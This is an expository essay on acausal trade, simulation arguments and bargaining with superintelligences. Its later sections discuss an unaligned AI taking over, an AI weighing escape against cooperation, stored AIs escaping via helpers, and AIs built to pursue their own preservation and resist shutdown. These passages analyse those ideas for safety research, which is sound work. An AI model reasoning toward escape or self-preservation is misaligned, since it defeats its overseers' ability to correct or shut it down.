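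Heinen's argument about imperfect simulations is better. Small errors grow over time, so a simulation will drift from the universe it is meant to copy, and nobody can detect the drift without seeing the original. A simpler AI would also fall behind when simulating a more complex one. To prevent this, the traders would have to agree on a limit to their complexity, which they can't do unless they can already trade.

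That is a serious difficulty for AIs that rely on predicting each other's every move, but even they may not need exact prediction. *acausal normalcy* explains that agents can write arguments or formal proofs about each other, which takes much less computation than simulation and avoids the endless regress of A simulating B simulating A. An agent might prove that another will cooperate without knowing anything else about its behavior.

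Neither argument applies directly to Life's Pact. Its hosts start their simulations with random laws and conditions, and reward any inhabitants who turn out to keep the pact. They aren't trying to copy a particular universe, so the simulation has no original to drift away from. The simulated civilisation only has to reason about what such a host would do, not simulate it. Hosts mostly simulate universes simpler than their own, so they don't need a limit on complexity.

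Heinen's last objection does apply to the pact. We don't understand consciousness, and it may not be mathematical. If a simulated mind has no experiences, nobody enjoys the reward simulation, and a civilisation that knows it is conscious can conclude that it isn't in one. Most writing about simulated people assumes that they have experiences, and mako yass and Madsen assumed this too.

### Cooperation without simulators

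In 2017, within a month of publishing his paper, Oesterheld described a different way for humans to trade acausally in the thread and asked whether the disproof was relevant to it. mako yass gave the outline but didn't say how it applied to Oesterheld's proposal.

His example in the thread was someone who cares mostly about utilitarian considerations and less about justice. If many distant agents who reason the same way care a lot about justice, that person has a reason to give justice more weight here, because those agents then become more likely to give weight to utilitarian concerns where they are.

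Oesterheld's paper includes a simple version of the calculation. Suppose a group of agents all make the same choice. Each can produce b units of value by its own standards, or B units for each of m others picked at random. If they all help others, each agent is picked m times on average and receives mB, though not necessarily from the agents it helped. Helping is therefore better when mB is greater than b, whatever the size of the group. For example, if each agent can either gain 1 unit for itself or give 0.5 units to each of three others, helping is better because each can expect to receive 1.5 units.

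Real agents won't match so perfectly, but Oesterheld argues that large numbers make up for weak correlation. If your cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. It doesn't matter if 99.99% of agents ignore the idea, as long as there are enough others.

The evidence that people reason this way is mixed. When Hofstadter put a similar game to 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. In another experiment that Oesterheld cites, players of a prisoner's dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know. The players seem to have treated their own choice as evidence about a choice they couldn't see, though the usual explanation is that they were being irrational. Oesterheld doubts that most people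 have strong intuitions of this kind. mako yass disagreed "passionately" and thought that much of morality comes from these intuitions.

The measure objection barely applies to this proposal. Its partners can live in distant parts of our own universe, under the same laws, so they have no complexity penalty, and the trade needs no resources from a richer universe. The gains come from differences in what agents want. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who has already removed most of the suffering in its world can either gain 1 more unit by its own standards or produce 100 units for agents with other values. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which gives the idea its later name, also attributes the gains to diminishing returns and describes the agents' situation as a collective prisoner's dilemma.

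Measure still affects how much each partner's cooperation counts. If your only partners lived under laws 10 bits longer than yours, even a hundredfold gain would be worth about a tenth of what you gave up. But you can rely on partners with simpler laws, while the pact depends on rich hosts. Oesterheld's calculations also assume a finite number of agents. In an infinite multiverse, some measure would have to replace the count, and he expects most of his conclusions to survive that change.

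The proposal offers less than the pact does. Agents have to care about what happens in places they will never see, and they need some idea of what the others value. A civilisation that cares only about its own future gets nothing from the proposal, because distant agents will not give it an afterlife, however well they serve its values.

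## What has mako yass argued since about deals between superintelligences?

mako yass gave up on the pact but not on trade between universes. In September 2025 they defended it in the comments under Ebtekar's question about how such trades could work. The defence doesn't involve heavens or chains of hosts. It is about how a superintelligence could predict strangers well enough to deal with them, and why neither side would cheat.

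### Adequate confidence

An objector argued that traders know too little. If the multiverse is finite, they don't know how many other agents exist or what share would trade with them, and if it is infinite, they don't know the measure. mako yass called these "baby problems for baby animals" and argued that a trader needs only adequate confidence, which a superintelligence could get by simulating the histories of other species, or by surveying the technological species within its reach and extrapolating.

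Simulating a mature superintelligence would take far too much computing power. mako yass argues that values lock in after the singularity, the point at which AI drives its own improvement and progress becomes extremely fast, and that intelligence and technology probably level off near a ceiling. A simulation can therefore stop once a civilisation's values have settled, before the civilisation grows too large to compute.

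Sampling suits this kind of problem. If a superintelligence ran 10,000 histories and 3% of them produced a civilisation willing to trade, its margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point. No simulated history has to match a real one, so the drift that worried Heinen matters much less. But the 3% applies only to the laws and starting conditions the superintelligence chose to simulate, and a survey of its neighbours covers only one set of laws. Neither method shows how much weight to give a universe with different physics, so the objector's point about measure still stands.

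The lock-in claim also needs support. In comments from 2026, mako yass argued that species shaped by Darwinian competition lose to those that deliberately redesign themselves. A species could remove its desires to fight better, but it would never get them back, and the sacrifice would rarely be worth it because winning depends mostly on moving first. This argument gives civilisations a reason to protect their values but doesn't show that they succeed in doing so.

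When someone asked for important applications, mako yass admitted to not being sure of knowing "any really important multiversal trade protocols". One reason is that a computer here can run the same programs as a computer elsewhere, given enough time and memory, so another universe may have little to offer us that we couldn't make ourselves. Humans also don't seem to want anything with strange computational properties. In the 2025 comments, mako yass defended the possibility of trade but left the search for useful trades to superintelligences.

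### No moment to defect

In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts you will pay him there. Once you are in town, you can keep your money.

mako yass argued that traders in separate universes never reach the town. You never see your partner comply, and there is no before or after between your action and theirs, so you can't wait for them to deliver and then back out. They comply only if they work out that it is in your nature to comply too.

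mako yass also doubted that developers need to avoid building an AI that uses causal decision theory, because it would usually correct its decision theory later. That is questionable here. A causal reasoner who expects to meet drivers in the desert has a reason to become someone who pays, because the change will affect what those drivers see. Changing itself has no effect on anyone in another universe. It might still cooperate if it suspected that it was inside its partner's simulation, where its behaviour would affect the partner directly.

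At some point, a trader also learns about its own position, even if it never sees what its partner does. A 2024 dispute about quantum branches shows why that matters.

### Could survivors elsewhere pay an AI to spare us?

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, supposes that humanity loses control to an AI with goals of its own, while people in other branches or similar civilisations build an AI that shares their values. Matolcsi proposes that these survivors simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If an AI takes over in a simulation but leaves its humans alone, the survivors give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to give up one planet for a good chance at ten.

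Nate Soares, who had argued against similar schemes, objected that the survivors may have too little to trade. Being 20% confident of success doesn't mean that 20% of quantum branches succeed. If success needed 75 more quantum coin flips to go our way, only about one branch in 38 billion trillion would survive. Its people couldn't obtain a single star for the rest, even if they gave up everything they had.

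More distant civilisations might survive more often, but they would have to work out whom to give resources to. Soares argued that the amount they can offer each recipient halves with every bit of information they lack about which civilisations really existed and fell. If one in a billion distant branches survives, that accounts for about 30 bits. If the survivors' best model leaves another 50 bits of uncertainty, the total is 80 bits, so they can't offer a star either. Soares thought the remaining uncertainty could easily be 1,000 bits.

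This would be a serious problem for mako yass's plan, which relies on samples and never identifies a particular partner. But Matolcsi answered that the AI faces the same uncertainty as the simulators, and that the simulators needn't match any particular AI if they can sample fairly from the kinds that arise. For example, if 1,000 civilisations fail, 1,000 succeed, and there are 100 equally common kinds of AI, each kind takes over ten real worlds. If each successful civilisation simulates one kind at random, each kind also appears in about ten simulations. By sparing its humans everywhere, a kind gives up ten planets and gains 100. If there were only one kind of AI, it would give up 1,000 planets and gain 10,000, which is the same ratio.

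While settling the terms of a bet on the question, Soares conceded that the objection was wrong. The simulations are themselves physical events, and in the extreme case the simulators could wait for real aliens to evolve nearby and use those aliens' AI as the sample. Even if the simulators' guesses were spread very widely, an AI that found the simulation convincing should accept the deal.

Another commenter, dxu, disputed the concession, arguing that most of the histories simulators consider plausible never happen anywhere, so most simulations should differ noticeably from anything physics would produce. An AI whose world shows no such differences could then conclude that it is probably real. This argument depends on whether an AI could detect the differences, and Matolcsi had assumed it couldn't. The payment objection is therefore weaker than it first looked, but the participants didn't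 fully settle it.

Soares still had a different objection, which was that an AI could store copies of its makers and sell them to aliens it meets, with no need for simulations. He expected the result to be "weird rather than nice", because some buyers would be kind but others would have purposes of their own. He accepted, though, that the share of aliens who would buy out of contractual obligation wasn't vanishingly small.

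Lucius Bushnaq suggested that an AI that wins could run competing simulations of its own youth, so that young AIs would expect to be in a world where ignoring humans is safe. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources and the contest is over rewards, where humans who badly want to save Earth might offer more than an AI that values every planet equally. Sparing humanity could also slow the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi estimated that a year's delay would lose no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, which is much more than one planet, but the survivors could still compensate the AI for it.

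The survivors can also defect, because they already know they survived and will gain nothing more by keeping the bargain for the sake of less fortunate branches. Wei Dai argued that people today can't bind their descendants to keep it, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all their future money on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a vow if it covered only one part in a hundred million of their money. The temptation to defect once you know which side of the bargain you are on remains, even though mako yass is right that a trader never sees the other side comply.

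### Proofs, norms and a simulated Earth

In Andrew Critch's account of acausal normalcy, agents rely on proofs more than on simulations. Such proofs can look circular, but they needn't be. Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose the members follow this rule: if we can prove that a proof of x would make x true, we cooperate. A result called Payor's lemma shows that they do cooperate:

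1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" holds automatically.
2. So anyone with a proof of x can also prove that conditional statement.
3. By the rule, the members then cooperate. A proof of x would therefore make x true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of the conditional statement, so the condition in the rule is met.
5. The members cooperate, and x is true.

The proof covers only agents who follow the rule, though, and a civilisation still has to estimate how many such agents exist elsewhere. Surveys and sample histories of the kind mako yass described would help with that estimate, so the two approaches are compatible.

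Critch also thinks pairwise trade is inefficient, and that it would be better to produce what many civilisations value, and better still to help decide which norms they adopt. He expects those norms to include respect for boundaries, such as getting a civilisation's consent before visiting it or sending copies of yourself into its territory. On this view, moral philosophy is already a rough attempt to work out what reflective beings would agree on.

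One commenter accepted that thinking about the whole economy is useful, but doubted that its norms would look so human, suggesting that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we haven't discovered. Another asked why civilisations wouldn't simply merge their goals. Critch replied that merging needs boundaries too, because a partner could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. He doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, and says the norms won't solve AI safety.

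Tom Davidson defended simulations more strongly in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, which prompted an exchange in 2026. He argued that people who simulate Earth for entertainment would sell what they learn to would-be traders in their own universe. A commenter pointed out that people often produce information useful to others without selling it. Entertainers might also rerun events and keep the most exciting outcome, which would make their results a poor sample.

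Another objector said that every decision theory we have is seriously flawed, so we can't be confident that acausal trade happens at all. The reply was that several plausible theories seem to allow it, and only some powerful agents need to follow one of them. The objector wasn't reassured, because no decision theorist had thought updatelessness worth investigating during the field's first half-century.

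The same exchange raised the problem that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so one could collect favours from civilisations that never simulated it and give nothing back. The reply was that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Each could then reward only those it sees rewarding others. This might be stable, but the participants didn't show how civilisations that can't communicate would all settle on it. mako yass's 2025 comments don't address free-riding.

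### Simulation without richer hosts

In 2025 mako yass described the simulation hypothesis as "an implication of the simplest possible hypothesis", which seems to conflict with the 2017 disproof. The disproof depends on the Solomonoff prior, which mako yass hadn't abandoned. In another 2025 comment, mako yass used the same prior for the probability of being one observer rather than another, on the grounds that it is the minimal assumption, without insisting that it is correct.

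The two positions are consistent. The disproof did not cover hosts with physics like ours, and the 2025 argument relies on the economics and technology "that we already know", which suggests hosts of that kind. Their simulations could be common even if richer universes have almost no measure.

But the 2025 argument doesn't show that we are in a simulation. mako yass compared simulations to black holes, which we should believe in because gravity implies them, even if nobody has seen one. That is a good reason to think simulations exist somewhere, but it doesn't show that we live in one, just as the existence of black holes doesn't show that we live inside one. We would also need to know that civilisations survive long enough to run simulations and choose to run a great many. The more of them follow mako yass's earlier suggestion and refuse to, the weaker the case becomes.

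Another difficulty is the amount of computation a simulation needs. mako yass rejected the popular idea that physics looks designed for efficient computation, because much of it isn't discrete and the work of simulating it grows exponentially with the number of particles. Tracking 300 interacting particles with two states each could take 2^300 numbers on an ordinary computer, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hosts with our physics would have to approximate, and mako yass expected them to compress the simulation intelligently. An approximate world may be good enough to live in, but it is harder to use as evidence about what a real civilisation would do.

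### Storing AIs that cooperate

mako yass's most practical proposal involves no other universes. In March 2024 mako yass suggested that developers keep a copy of every potentially powerful AI, including any they find to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers didn't intend. If the AI helped researchers understand and verify AI systems, even at the cost of exposing itself, people could reward it later, when they are better able to judge what it gave up. An AI that expects deletion has nothing to lose by trying to escape.

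The offer works best on a concave agent, which gets most of its possible utility from a small amount of resources. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* explains that such agents are called concave because the curve of their utility, plotted against the resources they control, bends down.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of escaping and taking everything, and gets nothing if it fails. It thinks there is a 50% chance that humans will later give it 1% of all resources if it cooperates. If that 1% would give the AI 90% of its maximum utility, it can expect 45% of the maximum from cooperating and 20% from trying to escape, so it cooperates. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it can expect only 0.5% from cooperating, so it tries to escape. Under a policy of deletion, cooperating is worth nothing to the AI in either case.

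mako yass gave two examples of AIs that might be concave. One cares only about what its sensors show, and would be content with a permanent illusion of a perfect world. The other wants to raise its reward to the largest number its software can store, so people could let it do that and keep its computer running. Either would also have to be a patternist, which here means that it doesn't mind being frozen and restarted on different hardware.

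mako yass conceded that all this probably won't matter. Early misaligned AIs have to be concave and patternist, methods for catching escapes have to work some of the time but not always, and there must be no reliable way to detect misalignment directly. If each of those four had an even chance and they were independent, the policy would be useful about 6% of the time. mako yass recommended it anyway because storage is cheap and the archive would be interesting to have.

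Unlike traders in separate universes, the humans here get the AI's help first and decide later whether to keep their side of the deal. mako yass thought an AI that had read everything about its makers could judge whether they would keep their word, and that people would enjoy having these creatures around as living monuments. That may be true, but an AI has to believe it before giving up its only chance to escape.

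Commenters raised a more direct danger, that a stored copy makes escape easier. An AI could build a helper that takes over and then releases the original from the archive. Stored AIs might also side with a future hostile AI that promised to revive them. But one commenter argued that an AI that depends on humans to revive it has a reason to keep them alive and in control. Another suggested encrypting the copies so that only far more powerful computers could open them. mako yass's precaution was to stop the archive from sending out large amounts of data, which protects against theft over a network but not against an AI that already controls the building.

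Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has since made a similar promise about storage. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of all its publicly released models and those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This falls short of mako yass's proposal. The commitment may not cover a misaligned model that the company catches during training, since that model may never be released or significantly used internally, and keeping a model's weights isn't a promise to reward its cooperation. mako yass also wanted surviving companies to take over the archives of any that went out of business.

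In a later note, mako yass wondered whether developers should aim first for "incentivizability" instead of alignment. It might be simpler and safer to build a system that provably pursues its own preservation than one that pursues a rough approximation of human values, and people would know what to offer it. But the system would also have a strong reason to resist being shut down, so the plan depends on people still being able to protect it or withhold protection. mako yass was also unsure whether threats, and bargaining power based on wealth or strength, are a legitimate part of rational bargaining.

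### Privacy and proofs of peace

mako yass conjectured in 2025 that the best arrangement for negotiators is complete privacy combined with the ability to reveal and prove any particular fact, and that further transparency wouldn't lead to better deals. This contradicts the usual assumption that negotiators have to give up some privacy to trust one another. The relevant technology is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets you prove a statement about hidden data without showing the data. For example, a buyer could prove they have enough money for a purchase without revealing their bank balance.

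mako yass offered no proof, and economists have studied a complication called unravelling. Suppose four buyers would pay at most 50, 60, 70 and 80 for the same item. The first proves that 50 is their limit, to get a low price. The seller now knows that the others would pay at least 60, so the second buyer has a reason to prove their limit too, and so on until only the last is silent, which reveals that their limit is 80. In a case like this, compulsory transparency would indeed add nothing, but only because voluntary proof has already destroyed everyone's privacy.

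In 2026 mako yass applied similar ideas to contact between species, arguing that a species whose members can't prove their beliefs to others makes a poor trading partner because nobody can trust its offers. If it also can't produce what mako yass called a "pan-species peace proof", others would probably destroy most of it on first contact. But mako yass didn't expect endless war, since most powerful agents would only be trying to keep control of their own territory.

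mako yass had also discussed machines that could read human minds. These wouldn't need to expose a person's whole memory, because an audit could ask specific questions and return only statistics. A critic pointed out that a belief based on careful study may look the same in the brain as one based on wishful thinking. mako yass suggested checking indirect signs, such as how long an entrepreneur had spent rehearsing a pitch compared with investigating the risks.

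A peace proof would be harder to check than an entrepreneur's sincerity. It would have to cover every weapon and AI the species controls, and the inspectors would need some way to know that the proof left nothing out.
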